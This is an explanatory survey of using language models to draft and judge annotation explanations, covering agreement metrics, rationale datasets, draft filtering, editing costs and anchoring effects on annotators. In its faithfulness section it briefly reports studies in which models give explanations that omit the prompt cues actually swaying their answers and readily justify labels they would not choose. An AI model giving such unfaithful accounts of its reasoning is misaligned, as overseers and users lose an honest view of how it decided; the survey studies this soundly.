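# Machine-written explanations in data annotation: drafting them with language models and judging them against human ones

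## What explanations are for in annotation, and what "better" can mean

Data annotation means attaching labels to examples so that researchers can train or test a computer model on them. A project starts with a collection of items (film reviews, news articles, pairs of sentences) and a fixed set of labels. Human annotators read each item and choose a label, following written guidelines that define the labels and settle borderline cases. The reference label, or gold label, is the one the project finally treats as correct, often after a majority vote among several annotators.

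Many annotation projects also call for a short text explaining why an item gets its label. This text is called an explanation or, in many research papers, a "rationale". Until recently, people wrote almost all of them. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets that contain explanations and found that more than 90 percent used human annotation. Language models can now draft explanations cheaply, and in several studies annotators have preferred these drafts to what people wrote. It is harder to determine whether the drafts are better, because "better" has at least seven meanings here and a text can do well on one while failing another.

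### Measuring agreement

The standard check on annotation is to have two or more people label the same items independently and see how often they agree. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading when one label is rare. Artstein describes a task in which annotators look for passages where a gene gets a new name. About 200 of the text's more than 19,000 words belong to such passages. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with none in common, would still agree on about 98 percent of the text.

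Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form as

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce if someone dealt out the same labels to the items at random. Artstein's two annotators disagree on about 400 words in 19,000, or 2.1 percent. Chance would produce almost exactly as much, so their alpha is about zero. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a negative value means that annotators disagree more than chance predicts. Social scientists commonly ask for 0.8 and treat anything between 0.667 and 0.8 as good enough for tentative conclusions only.

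Agreement on judgements about explanations rarely gets near those thresholds. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021), three annotators per item chose between two explanations, and alpha ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 across the twelve reported comparisons. Some of the disagreement may come from careless reading and some probably comes from real differences in what people want from an explanation, but alpha alone cannot separate the two.

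### Explanations as product and as aid

Wiegreffe and Marasović give three reasons why projects collect explanations. Explanations can serve as an extra training signal for a model that predicts labels, as examples from which a model learns to explain its own predictions, and as a standard for evaluating the explanations that models produce. They can be highlighted words in the item, free text, or structured text that follows a prescribed pattern, such as a chain of facts. Free text can bring in knowledge that the item lacks, and it is the form that matters most for drafting with language models.

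In all three cases the explanation is the product, the data that the project is paying for. When the product is a label, a project can also show annotators an explanation as an aid while they are still deciding, in the hope that they will decide faster or more accurately.

These uses need different tests. When the explanation is itself the product, the label is settled before anyone judges the text, and the tester can hold it fixed. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this by showing raters the reference label, telling them to treat it as correct even if they disagreed, and hiding the other answer options, because in pilot studies they had struggled to judge an explanation fairly when they disputed the answer. This design is sensible for a dataset of justifications, but it cannot test an aid, because the raters already have the answer that the aid is supposed to help them find. Testing an aid means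 giving people items whose labels they do not know, letting some decide with the explanation and some without, and scoring their decisions. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) take the user's performance on the task as the final measure when a model assists human decision-makers.

### Two tasks and three datasets

Much of the evidence on drafted explanations comes from two tasks. In natural language inference, the annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). If the premise is that an adult holds a stick and the hypothesis is that the adult is walking away empty-handed, the label is contradiction. The best-known collection, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs. The premises were existing image captions, and crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis for each label, according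 to *NILE* (2020), a paper on a system trained with this data.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to SNLI. Annotators saw a sentence pair and its label, highlighted the words that mattered, and were then asked to explain the label using those words. The researchers graded 1,000 of the explanations by hand and found an error rate of just under 10 percent overall and almost 20 percent for entailment, where annotators tended to give only part of the reason or repeat the premise.

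Camburu and colleagues also trained a network to guess the label from the explanation, without the premise or hypothesis, and it was right 96.83 percent of the time. That is no fault in a dataset of justifications, but when explanations serve as aids, an annotator who reads one before deciding has in effect seen somebody else's label. This can cause anchoring, where a suggestion seen first pulls a person's judgement towards it.

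The other task is commonsense multiple choice. CommonsenseQA contains everyday questions, each with five answer options in its current version, one of them correct. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E, a set of explanations for these questions. One crowdworker per question saw the correct answer and had to justify it. Automatic checks caught explanations of under four words and plain copies of the question or the options, but much of the remaining text was poor. In 2021, Aggarwal and colleagues released ECQA as a better set for the same questions, with annotators explaining why the correct option is right and the others are wrong.

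CoS-E also shows how much a classifier's accuracy can depend on what an explanation reveals about the answer. Rajani and colleagues' classifier answered 63.8 percent of the questions correctly. Adding the human explanations during training raised this to 65.5 percent. When the classifier could also read the human explanation at test time, accuracy rose to 89.8 percent. The researchers called this set-up unfair because the people who wrote the explanations had seen the answer.

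### One question, three explanations

The different meanings of "better" are easiest to see on a single case. CommonsenseQA contains the question "What is the result of applying for job?" (the missing article is in the original). The options are anxiety and fear, increased workload, praise, less sleep, and being employed, and the last is the reference label. Wiegreffe and colleagues print three explanations of it:

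- **CoS-E:** "being employed applying for job" (correcting an obvious scanning-type slip in the last word).
- **ECQA:** "Applying for a job is followed by attending interview which results in being employed." The annotator then added that applying might not lead to any of the other outcomes listed.
- **GPT-3:** "Applying for a job can result in being employed", with the added remark that this is a positive outcome.

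GPT-3, an OpenAI language model far weaker than current ones, wrote its sentence after seeing the question, the reference label and a few worked examples. Someone judging the three texts could ask any of the following questions.

| Criterion | Question about the text | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Do readers choose it over another text? | Side-by-side choices, with ties reported separately |
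| Satisfaction | Do readers feel that it meets their needs? | Ratings of the text |
| Plausibility | Does it sound convincing, true or not? | Readers' judgement |
| Truth | Are its statements correct? | A check against the facts and the item |
| Support for the label | Do its statements favour this label over the others? | A reading with all the possible labels in view |
| Usefulness | Do people do the task better with it? | Scored decisions with and without it |
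| Faithfulness | Does it report what led its author to the label? | Tests of the author's decision, such as changing the supposed reason |

All three annotators preferred GPT-3's sentence to the CoS-E text, and two of three preferred it to ECQA's. Wiegreffe and colleagues picked this item to illustrate a GPT-3 win, so it does not show how often that happens, although annotators did often prefer GPT-3's explanations. The ECQA text was also at a disadvantage because its closing remark dismisses options that the study's interface had hidden from the annotators.

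These votes don't measure satisfaction, because a reader can prefer one of two texts without being satisfied with either. There are no published satisfaction ratings for these three.

GPT-3's sentence is probably also more plausible than the CoS-E text. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing about a prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct, and a smooth, modest sentence is more convincing than a clumsy one. The CoS-E text is a string of words from the question and the answer, and it makes no claim that could convince anyone.

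GPT-3's explanation also does best on truth, mostly because it uses the word "can". ECQA's annotator wrote that applying leads to an interview and the interview to employment, which is false as a general statement because many applications go unanswered and many interviews don't lead to a job. The remark about the other options is doubtful too, since people do lie awake before interviews. The CoS-E text is neither true nor false.

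Judging the explanations by how well they support the label reverses their ranking. GPT-3's sentence is true because it says only that applying for a job *can* result in being employed. Applying can also result in anxiety and fear, so the sentence gives the reader no reason to pick one option over the other. Its remaining point, that employment is a positive outcome, is equally true of praise. ECQA's text contains the false generalisation but explains the most, because the interview it mentions is the only fact in the three texts that connects the question to the answer.

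Wiegreffe and colleagues asked raters whether each explanation offered facts or reasoning beyond the question and answer, because they had noticed some that only restated the question with the answer filled in. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-3's explanations for CommonsenseQA averaged 0.1 on this measure, and ECQA's averaged 0.6. On overall acceptability, GPT-3's averaged 0.5 and ECQA's 0.1. Raters found the less informative explanations more acceptable, though the hidden answer options may partly explain this.

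Whether an explanation supports a label depends on the item as well as the explanation's text. In an example from Camburu and colleagues, "a woman is a person" correctly explains both why "a woman is in the park" entails "a person is in the park" and why it contradicts "there is no person in the park". A checker who reads explanations without their items will miss this.

As for usefulness, all three texts contain the words "being employed", so a reader who sees any of them can choose the right answer without understanding anything. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) found explanations that give away the answer in both CoS-E and ECQA. Explanations also have little room to improve accuracy, since *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) reports human accuracy of 88.9 percent on these questions. That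 paper rejects the task as a realistic application because people do not need answers to commonsense questions. Results on CommonsenseQA are therefore likely to offer very little guidance on showing explanations to annotators of legal or medical texts.

### When faithfulness applies

Faithfulness doesn't apply to the three explanations for the job question, because none of their writers chose the label. The crowdworkers were shown the correct answer, and GPT-3 had it in its prompt. Their arguments can be sound or unsound, but there is no decision behind them to misreport. Camburu's thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same distinction. It reserves "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation describes a model's decision-making, and uses "correctness" for whether it argues well for the right answer, regardless of any model.

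Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-3 answer the CommonsenseQA items itself, and it got 50.8 percent right. They compared its explanations of the reference label for items it answered correctly with those for items it got wrong. Average acceptability was 0.5 in both groups, but ratings for supporting the label fell from 0.7 for the items it got right to 0.3 for those it got wrong. They concluded that GPT-3's explanations were not faithful enough for real-world use. It seems safer to conclude only that the model could write an acceptable case for an answer it would not have given, so its explanation of a supplied label is no evidence of how it would have decided.

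When a model picks the label and then explains its choice, faithfulness does apply, and the explanation can lack it. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which superficial cues in the prompt swayed models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned the cues. Results are better for highlighted words. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked four openly available models to classify texts and mark the words that mattered. They measured plausibility by comparing the marks with human ones, and faithfulness by altering the input words to see how much the decision depended on them. The models' marks held up on the faithfulness test. It isn't safe to extend this result to free-text explanations, where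 there is often no particular word to remove.

Human annotators, too, may choose a label and then leave the real reason out of their explanation. Kunz and Kuhlmann note that human decisions can rest on subjective or biased criteria that the explanation omits. A faithful explanation can also support a wrong answer. To adapt an example of theirs, someone may work out 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 by adding first, get 10 instead of 5.5, and explain the steps exactly as taken. The explanation is faithful, and it is plausible to a reader who has forgotten that multiplication comes first.

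Human raters cannot determine whether a model's explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead. An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though all of those highlights misrepresent how the system reached its answer.

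## Drafting explanations with a model and having people check them

When a model drafts a project's explanations, people still need to write a few examples for it to imitate, decide what else goes into the prompt, and accept, edit or reject the drafts. The project can also generate several drafts per item and filter out the weak ones before people review them.

### Example explanations

A drafting prompt usually contains finished examples, each with an item, its label and an explanation, and ends with the item to be explained. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and they call prompting without examples zero-shot. Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote explanations for 115 training items. For each new item, they randomly chose 8 to 24 of the 115 as examples and shuffled them, because the choice and order of examples can change a model's output. For natural language inference, they chose the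 same number of examples for each label.

The researchers wrote their own examples because a model copies the faults in the examples it is given. When GPT-3 was given explanations from CoS-E, it reproduced a phrase that recurs in that dataset, "rivers flow trough valleys", including the misspelling. On all three datasets, raters preferred the drafts based on the researchers' examples.

The gain from examples is less obvious with newer models. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, had four models explain items from e-SNLI and from a set of 750 health claims, with and without four examples in the prompt. On e-SNLI, examples raised GPT-4o mini's word overlap with the human explanations only from 0.333 to 0.366. When the researchers gave the explanations to four small classifiers, GPT-4o mini's zero-shot explanations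 raised average accuracy by 19 points and its few-shot explanations by 17. But the examples came from the datasets, so the e-SNLI ones were ordinary crowd work, and the experiment can't show what carefully written examples would do. Current models don't need help with grammar, so examples are probably most useful for conveying a project's requirements, such as whether an explanation should also rule out the other labels.

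Sometimes it helps more to point the model at the right part of the item. In *XATU*, Zhang, Iso and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 often failed to explain edits to a text when simply asked, but did much better when tags marked the deleted and inserted words.

### Giving the model the reference label

People mark down explanations of labels they reject, which is the main reason to put the reference label in the prompt and also the reason to show it to raters. Some researchers instead let the model choose the label and keep only the items it labels correctly, but those tend to be easier, so the explanations look better than they are. This filter would also have removed about half of GPT-3's items on both tasks.

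The risk is that a model will produce an explanation supporting any label it is given, as GPT-3 did on the commonsense questions. On the inference pairs, Wiegreffe and colleagues' raters found its explanations slightly more acceptable when the model itself had chosen the wrong label than when it had chosen the right one (an average of 0.1 against −0.1, on the scale from −1 to 1).

This matters most when the reference label is wrong. In one of the researchers' own examples, the premise is that a red truck is behind the horses, the hypothesis is that the horses are becoming suspicious of my apples, and the dataset's label is "contradiction". Their explanation was that a red truck implies neither apples nor suspicious horses, which is a good argument for "neutral", so a reader can spot the mismatch. A writer who tried to justify the label would have written something that sounds like a contradiction,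 and the labelling error would have gone unnoticed.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, compared drafts written with and without the label. Their items pair an image with a message, such as "Make coffee at home", and the label records whether people found the image persuasive. Four models explained each label twice, first with the label in the prompt and then after choosing it themselves. The two versions averaged 91.6 percent similarity in meaning but only about 40 percent overlap in wording.

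That figure covers only the cases in which the model reached the reference label on its own, where supplying the label should matter least. Also, two explanations of the same verdict on the same image would probably score high regardless of how the model got the verdict.

In a second, more direct test, the researchers took 100 correctly labelled images per model, altered whatever the explanation had cited as evidence, and checked whether the model became less confident in its verdict. It did in 74.5 percent of cases, compared with 53.5 percent after irrelevant alterations, so the cited evidence had some bearing on the verdict. The researchers acknowledge that the result depends on how well the image edits worked, and that they cannot rule out justification after the fact. Their evidence suggests that supplying the label does little harm when the model agrees with it, but doesn't show what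 happens when the model disagrees.

A project can also ask the model for an explanation before showing it the label. In *OMIBench*, Chen, Luan and colleagues (2026) did this for more than 1,000 science olympiad problems with worked solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem, and a program kept those that ended in the correct answer. The researchers added the reference solution or answer to the prompt only if all 16 failed. This order also produces a list of items on which the model and the label disagree, which a person can check for labelling errors.

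This method works less well when the list of labels is short. A model guessing at random among five labels would have a 97 percent chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.8^16), and with three labels it would almost never miss. For such tasks it makes more sense to count how many attempts reach the reference label. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, even on olympiad problems. Reviewers found logical errors in 46 percent of the key steps in solutions that two models wrote for 100 of these problems.

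An explanation meant as an aid should leave out the label, even when the prompt includes it. Dhaini and colleagues told their models not to reveal or hint at the label. On e-SNLI, human explanations raised the classifiers' accuracy 10 to 12 points more than GPT-4o mini's did. But those human explanations nearly always reveal the label, so much of that lead may come from leakage.

### Generating five drafts and picking one

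The best-documented experiment in drafting several explanations per item used the GPT-3 of 2021, so it is now mostly of historical interest, but its arithmetic applies to any model. For each of 250 commonsense questions and 250 inference pairs, Wiegreffe and colleagues generated one draft by always taking the most probable next word, and four more by sampling words with some randomness. Three raters judged whether each draft was acceptable. The table gives the percentages that passed under a strict rule and a lenient one. The last row is calculated from the first two.

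| | Commonsense, all three raters | Inference, all three raters | Commonsense, at least two | Inference, at least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable draft | 46.3 | 31.5 | 77.9 | 51.0 |
| Sampled draft | 25.1 | 11.3 | 50.5 | 23.5 |
| At least one of the five | 79.5 | 51.2 | 97.7 | 79.5 |
| At least one, if drafts passed or failed independently | 83 | 58 | 99 | 83 |

Sampled drafts were much worse on average than the most probable one, but adding four of them greatly raised the chance of having at least one usable draft. If the five drafts had passed or failed independently, the chance that at least one would pass on a commonsense question would have been 1 − (1 − 0.463) × (1 − 0.251)^4, or about 83 percent. The observed figure was 79.5 percent. For inference, the observed figure was 51.2 percent, compared with 58 percent under independence.

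This shortfall suggests that failures cluster on hard items, where a model that has failed once is likely to fail again. Strict raters may explain part of the shortfall, since the same person judged all of an item's drafts together and could reject them all. Either way, a sixth draft is less likely to produce an acceptable explanation for the remaining items than the averages suggest. It is better to have a person check the label and then write the explanation, since dropping these items would leave a dataset of easy cases.

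The figures for the best of five also overstate quality, because the same noisy votes determine both which draft is chosen and how it scores. Suppose each rater has a 60 percent chance of accepting any given draft. All three raters will accept a particular draft 22 percent of the time, but they will unanimously accept at least one of the five 70 percent of the time. The project would then record a unanimously approved explanation, but three new raters would all approve it only 22 percent of the time. The votes here were noisy (alpha was 0.34 for commonsense and 0.39 for inference). The remedy is to choose the draft with one group of raters and report the votes of another.

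Having people pick from five drafts is expensive, so Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a filter to do it. They collected three votes on each of about 5,000 more drafts per task, then fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model to predict whether raters would accept a draft, given the item, its label and the draft itself. The filter chooses without access to the votes later used to score its choice, so its results don't have the selection problem.

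For 59.9 percent of the commonsense test questions, the filter picked a draft that all three raters had accepted. GPT-3's most probable draft met that standard for 52.0 percent, and a perfect filter would have reached 82.0 percent. The baselines in this test are slightly higher than the figures in the table, so this test's figures are comparable only with one another. On inference, the filter reached 38.7 percent, compared with 32.0 percent for the most probable draft and 52.4 percent for a perfect filter. When a fresh group of raters judged the same inference drafts, the filter's score fell to 35.0 percent and the perfect filter's to 46.4 percent, so the filter had not just learned the original raters' preferences.

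A filter given only the explanation, without the item or label, did worse than GPT-3's own ranking on both tasks, so polished writing alone is a poor sign of a good explanation. Training the filter on one vote per draft instead of three lowered performance by only 2.5 points on commonsense and 0.2 on inference. With a fixed budget, it is probably better to collect single votes on more drafts.

The researchers also had people rate the explanations for the 156 commonsense questions on which the filter had overruled the most probable draft. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rating for new information rose from 0.1 to 0.7, and for supporting the label from 0.5 to 0.9. Grammar fell from 1.0 to 0.8 and factual accuracy from 0.8 to 0.7. The gains outweighed the losses for this model, whose main fault was writing explanations that contained too little information. But a filter trained on overall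 acceptability can let in more factual errors, so a project that uses one should check facts separately.

### Filtering with a current model or with crowdworkers

A project today would more likely prompt a strong model to act as the filter than train a small one. Lee and colleagues built such a judge to check whether an explanation's claims match the image. Their first version, using GPT-5, did little better than chance. For example, it accepted "security personnel" where the image showed people in ordinary clothes with identification badges. They then tightened the guidelines, added five worked examples and switched to a newer model, GPT-6-astra. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on good and bad explanations, rose from 57.1 to 80.1 percent. Since they made all three changes at once, it isn't clear which helped.

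The improved judge passed 247 of 300 new explanations, and a majority of the human raters had accepted 238 of these, or 96.4 percent. This is less impressive than it looks, because the raters had accepted 271 of the full 300, or 90.3 percent. The judge rejected 20 of the 29 bad explanations, but also 33 good ones. Using it as a first screen cut the share of bad explanations from 9.7 to 3.6 percent, at about 1.7 cents and two seconds per explanation. The researchers estimate that it would cost 60 cents to have three people spend a minute each checking an explanation.

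In a study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 drafted an explanation, crowdworkers judged it valid or invalid, and the model tried again whenever they rejected it. To qualify, workers had to get more than 80 percent of 20 test examples right. Agreement among them was 80.27 percent, not corrected for chance. The researchers decided against having workers write the explanations because bad workers are hard to detect when answers are open-ended, and because many workers now use language models for writing tasks.

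Having a model redraft an explanation until a checker accepts it has the same weakness as picking the best of five drafts. If checkers wrongly pass one bad draft in five and the model never gets a certain item right, a bad explanation for that item has a 67 percent chance of entering the dataset within five rounds. Limiting the model to two or three attempts, then handing the item to a human writer, lowers that risk.

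### Expert checking

Valid-or-invalid votes are too crude for an explanation with many steps, any of which can be wrong. Chen and colleagues first used an automatic filter to remove solutions that had fewer than 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) or only paraphrased the question or the answer. Trained annotators then checked and repaired every remaining solution.

The annotators were graduate students with experience in academic competitions, and the researchers trained them to at least the level of a bronze medallist. Before annotating, the students worked through a written tutorial and took a calibration test, on which they had to agree with an expert's answers on at least 80 percent of the 30 items.

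The interface showed the problem, the correct final answer, the official solution if there was one, and one or more drafts. If no draft was correct, it showed three incorrect ones. Annotators checked that the inferences were valid, the calculations right and the non-trivial steps all present, that the reasoning led to the stated answer, and that a competent reader could follow it. Then they chose one of three actions:

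- **Minor edits**, if the draft was correct and complete but had awkward wording or inconsistent notation.
- **Substantive revision**, if the main idea was right but a step was missing or a calculation was wrong.
- **Complete rewrite**, if the reasoning was flawed throughout or too confused to repair.

The rule was for annotators to edit the draft only as much as a good result required, but to rewrite it when its structure got in the way and they were unsure whether to revise or rewrite. This is sensible, because revising a bad argument tends to leave its structure unchanged.

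A second person then audited each problem blind, rating its quality on a five-point scale and flagging defects. If the two people disagreed about correctness or their ratings differed by two points or more, a senior reviewer decided. Senior reviewers also re-examined a random 5 percent of the work every week. The dual review cost $5 per problem. Agreement on correctness reached a kappa of about 0.86 (kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement).

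The initial calibration test shows that someone can check a solution, but only continuing audits show whether they still do so in the sixth week. How much work the drafts saved is less certain. The paper's main text gives the reduction in human effort as about 20 percent, and the appendix gives it as about 60 percent. The lower figure may refer only to the step in which the model gets the answer and tries again, but neither figure is reliable enough to use for budgeting.

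### Letting the model improve what people wrote

People can also write the explanations first and have a model revise them. In *Multimodal UNcommonsense*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 26 graduate students to explain how an image fits with a surprising outcome, such as an image of a backpack on a bench with an arrest as the outcome. GPT-4o then revised the explanations to make the reasoning clearer and more specific. For ordinary images with strange outcomes, the average length rose from 16.3 to 44.6 tokens, almost the same as for explanations the model wrote by itself. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, also scored the revised explanations as more specific.

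Having a model revise human explanations is meant to keep the variety of human ideas and add the model's clarity, but the model may change what the writer meant. In one item, people get food poisoning from a well-stocked pantry. The human explanation is that "the air condition was bad there", that it was "too wet and hot inside" and that the food went off within days. In the revised text, the cause is the pantry's poor air condition, with its excessive humidity and heat. The revision reads better, but it implies that the air itself was bad, when the writer may well have meant a broken air conditioner.

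Son and colleagues asked people to rate how closely explanations resembled the human-written one in logic and quality. Human explanations that the model had revised averaged 3.36 out of 5, the same as explanations the model wrote from scratch. If revision preserved the writers' thinking, the revised texts should have scored higher. The raters may have responded more to quality than to resemblance, since the question mentioned both, but the result is not evidence that the writers' thinking survives revision. A project that has a model revise people's explanations should send each revision back to the original writer for approval.

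A model may change the original text even when told to leave it alone. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), researchers instructed models to keep human-written solutions intact and only insert extra reasoning, but the solutions came back shorter on average. Comparing the two versions word by word is an easy way to detect such changes.

### What writing, editing and judging cost

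The clearest comparison of writing with editing comes from medicine. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors answered patients' questions either from scratch or by editing a model's draft. Writing took an average of 52.0 seconds per answer and editing took 27.9. But the doctors changed only 23.6 percent of the drafts, and those took 50.2 seconds each, about as long as writing from scratch. The unchanged drafts must therefore have taken about 21 seconds each, so they accounted for almost all the time saved. A third method, in which doctors told the model what to change, took 46.4 seconds per answer on average and 85.3 seconds for the answers they changed.

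So editing saves time only to the extent that people leave drafts alone, and a project may be fast because people approve drafts without reading them. The doctors described long drafts as a "maze of information", so 21 seconds seems short. The timings can't show whether the unchanged drafts needed editing.

Even a small edit can correct a serious error. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), software developers corrected 50 model-written marking schemes for bug fixes. The median edit changed 14 percent of the draft, and no draft needed a complete rewrite. Yet some of the edits removed an invented explanation or a wrong diagnosis of the bug, and a marking scheme with the wrong diagnosis is useless even if the rest of it is good.

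Editors often remove material that a model has added. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), models rewrote statements from a citizen consultation for clarity, and annotators then corrected the rewrites. The corrected versions were closer to the original wording than the models' versions, which suggests that the annotators removed material the models had added. An editor should therefore compare the draft with the item, since an added claim can seem fine when the draft is read alone.

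Judging explanations is the quickest job. Wiegreffe and colleagues' raters took 35 to 39 seconds to judge five short explanations and earned 20 cents for the set, so three raters cost 60 cents per item. The tasks behind these figures differ too much for a strict ranking, but the typical failures are distinct enough to plan for.

| Work | Cost in the studies | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 52.0 seconds per medical answer (*Editing with AI*) | Thin or careless text; undeclared use of a model |
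| Editing | 27.9 seconds on average, 50.2 when the doctor changed something (*Editing with AI*) | Approval without reading; invented details left in |
| Judging | Under 8 seconds per short explanation and rater (Wiegreffe and colleagues) | Fluent but empty text passes; nobody repairs a near miss |
| Judging by a model | 2 seconds and 1.7 cents (Lee and colleagues) | Good explanations thrown out; some bad ones passed |

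The most direct way to guard against people approving drafts without reading them is to plant drafts with known errors among the real ones and count how many each person catches. Recording how long each person takes also helps. Wiegreffe and colleagues discarded the work of raters who were implausibly fast, as well as raters whose removal substantially raised agreement (alpha). The second rule is risky because the person who disagrees with everyone else may be the only one reading the drafts.

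## What drafted explanations do to the labels annotators give

Annotators who use an explanation as an aid read it before choosing a label, so accepting a draft too readily can put a wrong label into the dataset. The main worry is anchoring, where a suggestion seen before a decision pulls the decision toward it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect in 1974.

Annotators can also follow a draft for good reasons, because it contains a sound argument or a detail they had overlooked. Whether their reasons are good or bad, they will agree with the model more often, so a rise in agreement doesn't show whether the labels have got better or worse. To find out, researchers need items with trusted reference labels, including some that the model gets wrong.

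### Showing the model's label with and without an explanation

*Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested how drafted explanations affect annotators' labels, as part of a system that divides work between a language model and people. The language model labels every item and explains its choices. A second model, the verifier, uses 150 features of the item, label and explanation to estimate how likely each label is to be correct. People then re-label the items with the lowest scores.

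The researchers compared three versions of the re-labelling task. Some crowdworkers saw only the item, some also saw the model's label, and some saw the label and the explanation. One set of items came from SNLI, and the other was for stance detection, where the annotator decides whether a text is for or against something.

Megagon Labs, the research lab that developed the system, reports that people labelled the SNLI items more accurately when shown both the label and the explanation than when shown only the label or given no help. On stance detection, the differences between the three conditions were not statistically significant.

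These averages combine opposite effects. When the model was right, accuracy rose with the amount of help. When it was wrong, seeing its label made people less accurate, and adding the explanation made no difference. That is disappointing, because explanations are often recommended on the grounds that a weak justification will help people recognise a wrong label.

The justification may not look weak, since GPT-3 could write acceptable explanations even for commonsense answers it would not have chosen. Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025) also cite evidence that the mere presence of an explanation can make people rely on a model more, whether or not they should. Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* that wrong labels also misled crowdworkers judging truthfulness, although the workers reported less confidence when relying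 on the model led them to a wrong judgement.

### The break-even rule

Since right drafts help and wrong ones do harm, the overall result depends on how often the model is right. Let p be the share of items on which the draft is right, g the accuracy gained by seeing a right draft, and l the accuracy lost by seeing a wrong one. Both g and l compare assisted with unassisted annotators on the same items. The average change in accuracy is then

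change = p × g − (1 − p) × l

This is above zero when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × l. Adding p × l to both sides gives p × (g + l) > l, so drafts help only if

p > l / (g + l)

The rule is easy to check for annotators who copy every draft. If they would label a share *a* of the items correctly on their own, a right draft raises their average accuracy by 1 − *a* and a wrong one lowers it by *a*, so they break even when a share *a* of the drafts are right. Copying therefore helps only if the model is more accurate than they are. Annotators who think about the drafts can benefit from a less accurate model, provided that they follow right drafts more readily than wrong ones.

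Here is an example with invented numbers. Annotators working alone label 80 percent of items correctly. They reach 88 percent with a correct draft and fall to 56 percent with an incorrect one, so g is 8 points and l is 24. The break-even point is 24 / (8 + 24), or 75 percent. Accuracy rises by 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 24 = 4.8 points if the model is right on 90 percent of items, and falls by 4.8 points if it is right on 60 percent.

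A model can be right on 90 percent of a dataset and still be below the break-even point on the items that people see. The verifier in Wang, Kim and colleagues' system picks out the items that the model has probably got wrong. The better it does this, the weaker the case for showing people the model's drafts for those items. This may be why the model's help made no clear difference on stance detection, though there may also have been a real difference that was too small for the experiment to detect.

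Majority voting raises the break-even point further, from 75 to 83 percent, because it is good at removing scattered mistakes, but a wrong draft pushes all three annotators towards the same mistake. If three annotators in the invented project work alone and make their mistakes independently, at least two of them will be right on 89.6 percent of items. That rises to 96.0 percent with right drafts and falls to 59.0 percent with wrong ones, a gain of 6.4 points against a loss of 30.6.

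### How far an argument moves people

Showing annotators an explanation without the label may still influence them, because explanations are arguments. Palta, Rankel and colleagues found in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026) that arguments written by a model change people's judgements even on matters of common sense.

The study used 100 questions, half from CommonsenseQA and half from Social IQa, a similar collection about social situations. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each of two answers, the correct one and a wrong one. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is "bedroom". The argument for it is that bedrooms are private and quiet, and the argument against it is that people in many households share them, but neither adds evidence about the person in the question.

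People rated the plausibility of each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each combination of answer and arguments, giving 3,000 ratings. The table shows the averages. The first row is calculated from the changes the researchers report.

| Argument shown | Social IQa, correct answer | Social IQa, wrong answer | CommonsenseQA, correct answer | CommonsenseQA, wrong answer |
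|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments for wrong answers raised their plausibility ratings by almost half a point, while arguments against correct answers lowered theirs by more than a point. Surprisingly, people also rated correct answers as less plausible after reading an argument in their favour. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious creates doubt about it. A reader who already thinks an answer is very likely, and then sees someone argue that it is plausible, may conclude that it is only plausible.

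The drop in people's ratings may instead come from a difference between groups of raters. The ratings without arguments came from different people in an earlier study, and the new raters may just have been more reluctant to give a 5. The researchers also had 17 language models rate the same answers with and without arguments, and on average the models rated correct answers higher after a supporting argument. That could mean that people and models react differently, or that the drop among people comes from the comparison with the older ratings. A new group of raters who saw no arguments would have shown which explanation was right.

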